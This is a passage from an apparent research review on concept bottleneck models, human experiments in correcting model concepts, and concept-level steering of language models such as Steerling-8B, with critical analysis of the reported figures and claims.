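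The edits mostly made the concepts more accurate. Precision (the share of concepts marked as present that really are) and recall (the share of present concepts that are marked) either rose or stayed level. But the model's diagnoses tended to become less accurate. Clinicians who had used the sliders gave the right final diagnosis 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.46, when the usual threshold is below 0.05). Every clinician had the model and its concepts, so the experiment can't show whether either helped.

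In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, all but the first with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts were features of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Furby and colleagues trained one model on ordinary cards and another on a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens, so that the second would misread some cards in the games. On test images, the first model chose the best move 98.9% of the time and the second 81.3%.

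Of the 52 players who could edit concepts, 23 made a total of 243 edits. About two thirds of the edits were to the inaccurate model. The table shows how often players chose the best move.

| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts with sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts with sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
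| Sliders and saliency maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

The players who did best could see the accurate model's concepts but not edit them. Seeing concepts improved play compared with seeing only the suggested move (p = 0.042). Players who used the sliders to edit concepts did not score significantly higher than players without sliders (p = 0.27) or players who left their sliders alone (p = 0.195). With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders scored higher than those who left them alone. But each group had only 13 players, and players chose whether to intervene, so the difference may be due to more engaged players choosing to do so.

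The paper's summary rows list an accuracy of 83.3% for players who intervened and 84.7% for those who didn't, but the two labels are probably swapped, because every subgroup that intervened scored at least 83.4%. The rows that should summarise each model instead repeat the figures for players who saw only the suggested move.

Players' edits lowered the accuracy of the accurate model's suggestions, while the inaccurate model's suggestions stayed as accurate or improved. This is partly because the accurate model had few mistakes to repair, and partly because a larger share of the edits to it were exploratory (73 of 84, compared with 87 of 159 for the inaccurate model). An intervention curve based on people's edits therefore mixes corrections with experiments, so a fall in the curve does not prove that true corrections lower accuracy.

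That explanation works less well for the clinicians, whose edits improved the concepts without improving the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues think the model weights concepts differently than people do. Harm from partial corrections could also explain this, since the clinicians changed only two or three of the 22 concepts on a photograph they edited. The sliders may also have contributed. Bogani and colleagues object that intermediate values are hard to interpret for a concept that is either present or absent.

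One result does suggest that people notice errors. As the blackjack games went on, players made fewer edits to concepts the model had predicted correctly, but kept making about two edits per move to those it had predicted incorrectly.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran much larger experiments, with 705 participants after exclusions. One group had no help, another saw the model's answer, a third saw the answer and six concepts, and a fourth could also switch those concepts on or off. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether their answers were correct. The model got eight of the items right.

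The two tasks differed in how easy the concepts were to judge. In one, participants decided whether an email was legitimate or fraudulent, a familiar problem with rather vague concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two sparrow species apart using visible features. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% for the emails.

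| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, participants did better with any kind of help than with none, but showing concepts as well as the model's answer was not significantly better than showing the answer alone. When the model was wrong, though, participants who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Editing the concepts had no measurable benefit. Participants were right on 82% of the emails where they changed a concept and 83% of those where they didn't.

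On the sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without help. Participants were right on 88% of the birds where they changed a concept and 79% of those where they didn't. But 30 of the 86 people who could edit concepts never did, and those 86 as a whole were not significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the answer. Without the 30 who never edited, accuracy was 86%, which was just significantly higher (p = 0.049).

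Excluding the people who never edited a concept may also exclude the less motivated ones. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on the emails, where 31 of 87 people never edited. This is some evidence that motivation doesn't explain the result, though it might matter more on an unfamiliar task. The sparrow test also favoured CBMs because the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. This avoids the problems with CUB's species-level labels but makes the task easier than it would be in the field.

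The experiments also show how well people find wrong concepts. With the sparrows, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. With the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Let q be the share of displayed concepts that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that people change and a the share of right ones that they change. If each change stays in place, the edits make the list more accurate only when

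q × d > (1 − q) × a.

Edits improve the sparrow lists only if more than 13% of the concepts are wrong, and the email lists only if more than 29% are. An oracle, which corrects every wrong concept and changes no right ones (d = 100%, a = 0), improves any list that contains an error. If people edited the sparrow concepts the same way when only 3% were wrong, they would overwrite about five right values for every wrong one they repaired. They might well edit less if the model were that accurate. The instructions also invited participants to switch concepts to see what would happen, so some of these changes were probably experiments. Participants chose the species themselves, so a mistaken edit did not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

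A wrong concept can also make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of sparrows that the model had classified correctly, participants who could see but not edit the concepts seemed less likely to choose the right species when more of the concepts were wrong. Participants who could edit them showed no such decline. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's trend was clear by itself.

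The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study with only seven participants in which interactive concept explanations had positive results for radiologists' understanding, trust and accuracy in scoring prostate scans. In two related studies with ten participants each, explanations that highlighted parts of the scan got poor ratings and did not improve the detection of lesions.

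### Agreement and over-trust

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model. When clinicians made no edits, they agreed with the model on 81.8% of the judgements, well above its 70% accuracy. When they made edits, they agreed with its first answer on only 65.6%. The researchers infer that clinicians who didn't intervene trusted the model too much and that intervening brought trust closer to the model's accuracy.

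The clinicians may instead have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model, and the model may have been more accurate on the photographs where they did not use them. After the edits, agreement with the model's latest answer was still 65.6%. The paper also reports a rise to 78.1%, but that figure counts agreement with any answer the model gave at any point, so it could not have fallen.

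On the 60 blackjack moves where players edited concepts, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 46 times and with its last one 50 times. The increase might mean they trusted the model more, or just that they had adjusted the concepts until it suggested the move they wanted. Furby and colleagues warn that following the model after an intervention can lower accuracy. A player who misreads the situation could turn a right suggestion into a wrong one and then take the new suggestion as confirmation.

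Players agreed with the inaccurate model on about 75% of moves overall. The paper compares such agreement rates with the models' accuracies on concepts, 99.8% and 96.4%. But the inaccurate model was 81.3% accurate on moves, so its users were less sceptical than that comparison suggests.

In a related experiment, letting people guide a classifier made little difference to how accurately they judged its answers. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look ...*, asked 18 machine-learning experts to accept or reject a classifier's answers on CUB photographs. Some could choose which parts of the photograph the classifier should use, and it then gave a new answer. Over 1,400 decisions, participants with this control were right 73.6% of the time and those without it 72.7%. Both groups caught only about 60% of the classifier's mistakes.

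People seemed to think an answer was more likely to be right if it stayed the same after their changes. They rejected a wrong answer 52.6% of the time if it stayed the same, compared with 65.4% if their changes led the classifier to the right species. They also accepted right answers less often when those answers changed. The experts were steering attention, not correcting concepts, but a radiologist might reason the same way about a grade that stays the same after she edits a finding. That would be a mistake with a hybrid CBM that makes little use of its named concepts, because its answers would stay the same after almost any edit.

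Explanations alone can have a similar effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content, and relied on the AI more as a result. It recommends making users check the answer, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, overall trust was about the same with and without concepts. Participants who edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice, perhaps because they noticed its mistakes about concepts.

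### Unsure and mistaken corrections

A person correcting a concept may be unsure of the right value. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied corrections that express this uncertainty as a probability. A radiologist who is 70% sure that an X-ray shows a bone spur would enter 0.7 instead of 1.

The experiments began with simulated uncertainty on chest X-rays and on images made from handwritten digits. Even a little uncertainty made corrections much less useful to models trained on definite concept values. Training on uncertain concept labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training did harm. One likely reason uncertain corrections were less useful is that a label predictor trained only on definite values hasn't learned how to use a value like 0.7. In a leaky model, an intermediate value may have a different meaning. In the earlier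 example with two red-winged species, an overseer who entered an honest 0.6 for the first species would make the model predict the second.

CUB's annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but nobody recorded what probability "probably" stood for. Collins and colleagues found that accuracy after correction could depend heavily on the probability they chose for it. Corrections were also considerably less useful when they spread an annotator's doubt over every possible beak shape, because an annotator who can't decide between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak may still be certain that it isn't rounded.

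To get more detailed judgements, Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to describe two birds each, covering all 28 groups of concepts. For each group, participants selected the options they thought plausible and gave each one a percentage. This produced 4,984 annotations. The models had got about half of the photographs wrong.

The researchers checked whether people's percentages matched how often they were right. When someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the values they rate as 80% likely are correct. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were far off. The overall result looks better because participants correctly gave 0% to many rare options, such as purple. On average, people rated unlikely options too low and likely ones too high, perhaps because they rounded to 0 or 100 to save effort. The comparison relied on species-level labels, which the researchers accept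 only approximate the truth for each photograph.

When Collins and colleagues entered these judgements into concept embedding models, some of the judgements corrected wrong answers, but others made right answers wrong. These new errors occurred even with an approximately ideal rule for selecting the concept whose correction would help most. Training the models on uncertain labels reduced the problem somewhat but did not eliminate it. The participants never saw the model's predictions, so the experiment tests how well people judge concepts, not whether they notice a model's mistakes.

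Concepts that are hard for a model to predict may also be hard for a person to judge. In one of Pugnana and colleagues' examples, the model deferred five of a sparrow's 112 concepts to a person. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its bill was not clearly cone-shaped and its back was barely visible. If an overseer is given the concepts with the most uncertain predictions, they could therefore be the ones she is least able to judge. Collins and colleagues argue that models should learn when to request a person's judgement and when to rely on it.

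### Where people's edits helped

People's edits brought larger gains in two studies that did not ask them to correct individual predictions. One involved LACE, a recommender for text documents that is modelled on a CBM and represents a user's interests as a list of concepts. Furby and colleagues report that recommendation accuracy improved by 20–47% when participants edited these concepts. According to *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024), users select or deselect concepts in their profile.

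People editing their own profiles know their interests better than the system does, and can state them far more easily than they could search the whole collection for suitable documents. They therefore meet the first condition for a useful correction almost automatically. An edit to a profile can also affect many later recommendations, whereas a correction to an X-ray finding affects one grade. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed recommender in which users' edits to their interests take lasting precedence.

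In the other study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to edit the label predictor of a post-hoc CBM. The nine cases resembled the earlier one with tables and dogs. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photographs did not. Participants saw the ten concepts that counted most in favour of the class and removed those that made no sense. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished.

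On average, participants removed between three and four concepts per case and took 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. A program that used the test data to choose the best concepts to remove raised accuracy to 74.0%, so participants achieved over 80% of its gain. Retraining on images from the new setting raised accuracy to 82.4%.

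These participants only had to judge whether, for example, a cat should count as evidence of a keyboard, which takes common sense but no special training. They did not have to find a wrong score or decide whether a concept was present in an image. Each removal also applied to every later image. A radiologist could use this kind of edit to stop a model from relying on an irrelevant finding, but not to correct a grade that was wrong because the encoder had missed a bone spur. All 30 participants improved accuracy on average over the nine cases, but only eight improved it in every case.

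## Concept-level oversight of language models

The classifiers in the earlier experiments choose from a fixed list of answers, and their datasets record a true value for each concept. A language model writes open-ended text on any subject, so it would need thousands of concepts. Most of these have no recorded true value for an oracle to enter, and many prompts have no single right answer. Most experiments on language models therefore measure whether the text shows a concept after an edit, not whether the edit corrected a decision.

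Editing a concept score also has a different purpose in a language model. A bone spur score describes the X-ray, so a radiologist can check it against the film and correct a misreading. A score for "academic publishing" in a half-finished paragraph partly describes text that the model has yet to write, so someone who raises it is asking for different text. Researchers call this steering, which means pushing a language model's internal state toward or away from a concept while it generates text.

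### A list of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters and a built-in layer of named concepts. Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) described its design that August. The earlier *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen et al., 2025) used ChatGPT to define concepts for a few collections of reviews and news articles, such as sport, business and technology for the news. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists well labelled but far too narrow for a model trained on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

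They built a longer list of concepts from the kind of text the model would learn from. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with free-form phrases. The team grouped about 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 are tones, 38 refer to demographic groups, and eight concern AI alignment.

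A smaller network then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. Its labels take the place of the radiologist's readings, but they are much rougher. A language model rated how strongly each predicted concept was present in chunks held back from the network's training, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The average was 2.94, just below 3 (moderately present). The labels also record only presence, so a missing "sarcasm" label may mean that the text isn't sarcastic or that the network missed it.

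To check the concept names, Madsen and colleagues first showed nine annotators lists of words that are unusually common in chunks with a given label, covering 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of these concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

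The annotators judged whether a name such as "academic publishing" fits a set of words. This is decent evidence that the names make sense to people. But the annotators never saw Steerling's scores, so their judgments don't show whether the model scores a concept correctly in a particular passage, which an overseer would need to know.

### Three parts that add up to the original

Steerling generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every position in a block starts masked, and the model repeatedly fills in the masked position it is most confident about until none are left. For each position, 32 neural network layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary language model, an output layer multiplies h by a list of weights W_y for each possible token y to get that token's logit. A higher logit makes the token more likely.

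In Steerling, a concept module sits just before the output layer. One small network gives each known concept i a score kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned direction Kᵢ, another list of 4,096 numbers, and the module adds up these directions weighted by their scores. A second network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no names and which the model learns for itself during training. Whatever the two sums leave out goes into a residual, ε:

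k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ

û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer receives the sum of all three, so each token's logit splits exactly into a known, an unknown and a residual part:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

This exactness is a matter of arithmetic. Putting the definition of the residual back into the sum gives

k̂ + û + ε = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

The output layer therefore receives the same hidden state it would receive without the module, as Madsen and colleagues point out in an appendix. In Koh and colleagues' knee model, the label predictor receives no information about the X-ray except ten scores. Steerling's module blocks no information as long as the residual is included. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* nevertheless describes the module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

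The module shapes what the model learns. During training, the team randomly switched off part of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. They also often replaced the predicted known part with the one the labels implied. Both steps trained the output layer to rely on the concepts. But the residual is still there when the model is in use. In its documentation for the released code, Guide Labs lists the residual among the inputs to the output layer and calls it a small correction term.

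Leaving out the residual would reduce accuracy, though. Madsen and colleagues trained a version with 1.5 billion parameters and no residual. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, it answered about 31% of questions correctly, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing.

For the same reason, editing a concept score inside the module changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value. If someone lowers the score for "academic publishing" and the module then recomputes the residual, the residual grows by exactly the amount removed and the output stays the same.

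### How much the named concepts carry

To measure how far predictions depend on the concept module, Madsen and colleagues use a figure called concept contribution:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The share of the total not accounted for by the residual was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after a second stage of training and 0.893 after the model had learned to follow instructions. At that last stage, the residual accounted for a little over a tenth of the total.

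However, the numerator includes the unknown concepts. Suppose the known part of a logit is 4, the unknown part 4 and the residual 1. The contribution is 8/9, or 0.89. If the known part is 0.5 and the unknown part 7.5, the contribution is still 0.89, although the known concepts now supply only about 6% of the total. An overseer can't distinguish these cases from the measure. It also adds absolute values, so a known part of +5 and an unknown part of −5 both count in full even though they cancel.

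One of the smaller experiments suggests that the unknown part matters a good deal. Madsen and colleagues compress the directions of the unknown concepts to save memory. Without this compression, concept contribution rose from about 0.80 to about 0.90 with the same named concepts.

The unknown part and the residual are both side channels, and the unknown part is trained to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out of h. People can try to name unknown concepts afterwards by looking at the words they make more likely. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, unknown concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones, though the two sets of scores overlapped a lot. A name found this way is a guess about what training produced, and somebody would have to check it.

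### Four measures that improve with scale

Madsen and colleagues argue more broadly that the overhead of interpretability need not increase as models grow. They trained dozens of smaller models with and without the concept module, using both Steerling's design and the usual left-to-right design. They describe the module's effect on how performance scales as a small, fixed offset. If the list of concepts stays fixed, the module also takes up a smaller share of the parameters as models grow, from about 89% in the smallest version to 4% in Steerling and under 1% in today's largest models.

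More surprisingly, larger models did better on all four interpretability measures, in both designs. The measures are concept contribution, concept loss, independence loss and known concept alignment. Concept loss measures how well the model predicts the labels on a chunk, and independence loss measures how strongly the known and unknown parts vary together. For known concept alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept's direction favours most fit the concept's name. Steerling's results were also fairly close to the values predicted from the smaller models. Its concept contribution was 0.876 against a prediction of 0.915, and its alignment was 3.77 against 3.87.

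These results are good evidence that a large model can retain a concept layer, but weaker evidence that a larger model is easier to oversee. Steerling's concept loss, for example, is low (0.002) partly because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, almost all of them absent from any given chunk. The labelling network assigned about eight concepts to each chunk it had not trained on. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The measure may still improve with scale, but its value is little help in judging whether a particular score is right.

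Independence loss has a different weakness, because it detects only linear relationships. Mahinpei and colleagues had already tried to stop leakage by removing correlations, and failed. Steerling's separation was also unstable during training. Independence loss stayed low for most of the main training run, then rose sharply. The second stage of training brought it down to 1.546, but it climbed to 2.863 once the model had learned to follow instructions. Of the three versions, the one people would talk to therefore has the least separation between its known and unknown parts.

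Alignment comes closest to what an overseer needs because it tests whether raising a concept would favour words that fit it. It does not test whether the model scores the concept highly in the right passages.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests of ability, against 48% to 67% for six open models of similar size that used between two and sixteen times as much computing power. After instruction training it averaged 33.6% on six tests, while five comparable models ranged from 28% to 55%. A model with a concept layer can therefore score within the range of similar models, but the comparison can't show how much the layer reduced Steerling's ability, because the models also differ in their data and training.

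### Steering toward a concept and away from it

A person steers Steerling by changing its hidden state, not by overwriting a concept score. The program scales the concept's direction Kᵢ to unit length and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state at every masked position. It does this in a series of layers before the concept module, and the effect builds up from one layer to the next. If the edit works, the module then gives the concept a high score and the output layer makes words that express it more likely.

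The exact split of each logit is therefore of limited use. It predicts the effect of changing a concept's contribution at the last step while holding everything else fixed. But adding a direction several layers earlier also changes the unknown part, the residual and the scores of other concepts, by amounts the split does not predict.

Steering away from a concept raises another problem. Each direction makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Suppose that "academic publishing" adds 2 to the logit of "publisher" and −1 to the logit of "problem". Subtracting the concept lowers "publisher" by 2, as intended, but raises "problem" by 1. Madsen and colleagues saw this happen with a publishing concept, where plain subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Their solution is to subtract only the positive effects:

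new logit of v = old logit of v − s × max(0, effect of the concept on v),

where s sets the strength. They combine this with a push away from the concept in the earlier layers. The formula leaves "problem" alone, but it works as a penalty on particular words, and a text can often express the same idea in others.

The steering test used 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it showed the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Steering was compared with plain prompting, which puts the concept's name and description in front of the prompt.

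| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After second stage, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering produced the concept more strongly than prompting but made the text worse, and prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the concepts, mostly the less frequent ones, did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which did not include added directions.

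The second stage of training included short phases of steering practice, in which the program added a concept's direction at positions that expressed the concept. One penalty pushed the module's score for the concept towards 1, and another pushed the output towards words typical of the concept. This improved steering without reducing ability. The final combined score is still slightly below the score for prompting, which was measured on the older version of the model. Prompting might well have improved too, since the second stage improved the model in general.

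A model's response to an edit is also weaker evidence if the model was trained to respond that way, as with the networks that Espinosa Zarlenga trained to give right answers after corrections. When Steerling is steered toward a concept, it writes words typical of that concept partly because the last penalty trained it to. Its response therefore doesn't show that the concept's score is accurate in unsteered text, where an overseer would read it.

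Guide Labs makes larger claims than these numbers support. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents concept steering as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a two-step procedure in which an overseer finds the concepts that drove a harmful output and then suppresses them. The first step works only if named concepts account for enough of the output, and concept contribution does not show whether they do. The steering scores also don't test the second step, because they measure how well the model moves toward a concept, not away from it. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says that reliable control over combinations of concepts requires a model designed for it, but each of the 72 tests used a single concept.

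### Editing models that have no concept layer

Most language models have no concept module, so researchers look for concepts inside models that others have already trained. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Laguna and colleagues, showed how this can work for classifiers. They train a probe q, a small network that predicts concepts from the classifier's internal state z, using a fairly small set of labelled examples. When a person enters corrected concepts c′, the program looks for a new state z′ that minimises

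λ × ConceptLoss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′).

The new state, z′, has to fit the corrected concepts while staying close to the old state, and λ sets the balance between these two requirements. The rest of the classifier then computes an answer from z′. On chest X-rays, the classifiers that Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned for such edits responded better to corrections than CBMs did.

This is still correction in the full sense, because the X-rays have recorded findings and diagnoses. But it relies on a probe, which, as Madsen and colleagues stress, can find information about a concept that the classifier never uses. Editing the state to change the probe's output may then not change the classifier's answer. Fine-tuning addresses this by training the classifier to use the edited state, though it raises the same doubt about what a good response proves.

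With language models, researchers usually add a fixed direction, as in Steerling, instead of searching for a new state. They have to estimate the direction from examples, and the result can depend on small choices. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas, on Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. Using directions estimated from one formatting token near the end of the prompt, the researchers could steer the model toward about 75% of the fears. When they used the token next to it, they could steer the model toward only 9%. For moods, the token that had worked well for fears was the worst of the four they compared.

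Their own method picks the token separately in each layer, based on how strongly it attends to the words that introduce the concept. This and two other changes raised the success rate across all 512 concepts from under 50% to about 95%. A failed attempt at steering may therefore reflect how someone looked for the direction more than it reflects the model. Similarly, an overseer who suppresses a concept and sees no change can't tell whether the concept was irrelevant or the direction was poor.

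Sparse autoencoders find directions without starting from a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Some features are very specific, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But Madsen and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and in which random baselines matched trained autoencoders on some standard tests.

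*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives an idea of how many features are usable. Castillo, Liu and colleagues started with a dictionary of 65,536 features and kept 16,261 after removing those that were too rare, too common or too hard to interpret. They then merged related features and selected 844 groups as the controls for a new model, Mancelle-3B.

Mancelle-3B resembles a CBM more closely than most steering methods do. During training, one part of the model receives a list of which features are present in the next stretch of text and which are absent, and a second part predicts the words from that list and the earlier text. In use, the model predicts the list, and a person can change it before the model continues writing. The words can't alter the list once it is set. Castillo and colleagues report stronger steering than with prompting or added directions on comparable open models, though they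 call the result competitive against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the stronger of their two main comparison models.

A user of Mancelle-3B describes the desired behaviour in a sentence, and the program translates it into settings for the 844 controls. At first, these settings had a similarity of only 0.03 to those the researchers had derived from examples, where 1 would be a perfect match. A learned adjustment raised this to 0.41 on new concepts. So even with a well-made control channel, the program's settings can differ quite a lot from what the user asks for.

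### Steering against plain prompting

Steering should be compared with prompting, because anyone who wants different text can ask for it. Skirzyński and colleagues likewise compared corrected CBMs with the alternative of an ordinary network. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than added directions did. Sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines, although the test was hardly biased against them, since its concepts came from descriptions of autoencoder features.

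*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the comparison depends on how precise the request is. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts from personality, sentiment and language style, at three levels of detail. For example, the model might have to express autonomy at the broadest level, do so by describing decisions as its own at the next, and use the word "self-authored" at the finest. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores for Gemma-2-9B, one of three models tested.

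| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompting, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Direction trained on paired answers (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Average difference between paired answers (DiffMean) | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.11 |

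The figures for each level are averages over the three domains in Xu and colleagues' main results table. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for the added directions.

At the broadest level, the two better directions did as well as prompting. At the finest level, one had almost no effect and the other's score fell by more than a third. Exact words are easy to request in a prompt, so this level may exaggerate the gap between prompting and the directions. Still, an overseer's complaint is usually specific. She might want to remove from a medical answer the assumption that the patient is an adult, and a direction that makes the text more or less "medical" would not help her much.

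Concept-level edits can still be useful despite these results, because a prompt gives no information about why the model wrote what it did, and the model may ignore the prompt. For changing the text, however, the evidence so far mostly favours prompting, with Mancelle-3B as a partial exception.

### Repeating the earlier checks

An intervention curve requires questions with right answers and concepts with true values. Language models answer such questions. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, gave Steerling school mathematics problems, but only to measure its ability, and they edited no concepts. In a counterpart to the knee experiment, someone would change concepts that look out of place, then count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. Shen and colleagues' corrections to restaurant reviews came close to this, though their model only had to choose a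 number of stars.

Counting corrections is less informative for steering, because a single edit can apply to a whole text. Finding the concept that needs editing is harder. After the second stage of training, Steerling uses at most 32 known concepts at each position, so a text of 128 tokens can still have up to 4,096 named scores. The steering benchmarks don't test this search, because they supply the target concept.

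Steerling can rank concepts by their contribution to a passage, which is each concept's score multiplied by its effect on the chosen tokens. This ranking closely resembles the influence rule that Shin and colleagues tested on bird images, and it also misses concepts that the model has overlooked.

Madsen and colleagues illustrate leakage with a "sports" score that also carries information about gender. The name would then be incomplete even if the score's effect on the output were known exactly. In a smaller model, they compared two schedules for replacing predicted concepts with labelled ones. Alignment reached about 3.7 when they kept replacing them half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased the replacement out. This fits the earlier finding that training on true concept values keeps scores closer to their names, but the evidence is indirect because alignment measures the direction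 and not the information in the score. Skirzyński and colleagues' rounding test would be more direct if an assessor applied it to the known scores and held the other two parts fixed.

Nobody expects 33,732 concepts to cover everything a language model needs, so the open question is how much the model depends on its side channels. The version of Steerling without a residual answers only part of this question, because it kept the unknown concepts. Applying Debot and Marra's comparison to the unknown concepts and the residual together would answer more of it.

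Intervention harm is hard to define for steering because the edit has no true value. Steering lowers text quality, but this side effect is not the same as intervention harm. Steerling allows a more direct test because its training already replaces the known part with the one implied by the labels. Researchers could do the same on new text, for all concepts or only some, and measure the change in the model's loss. This would be a direct counterpart to full and partial corrections. The labels are rough, so part of any harm would come from them.

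The main lesson from Steerling about unfamiliar inputs is that the edit itself can be unfamiliar to the model, as the concepts that never became active showed. All 72 tests used the same prompt, and the steering scores come from versions of the model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. These results do not show how well steering works in a long conversation or in a specialised field.

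Finally, language models did most of the judging. The same model, Mistral-Small, tagged the text, named the concepts, rated their alignment and scored the steered output, so an error in how it interprets a concept could affect every stage. People who rated small samples of the labels gave slightly higher ratings than the model did, which is reassuring about the labels but not about the steering scores. Participants in Madsen and colleagues' study only rated names, whereas those in Bogani and colleagues' study looked for mistakes in a model's concepts and tried to fix them. An experiment like the latter with a language model could show people a flawed answer with its highest-ranked concepts and let them edit the concepts. It would need a second group who could only reword the prompt, and probably a third who corrected the text by hand.
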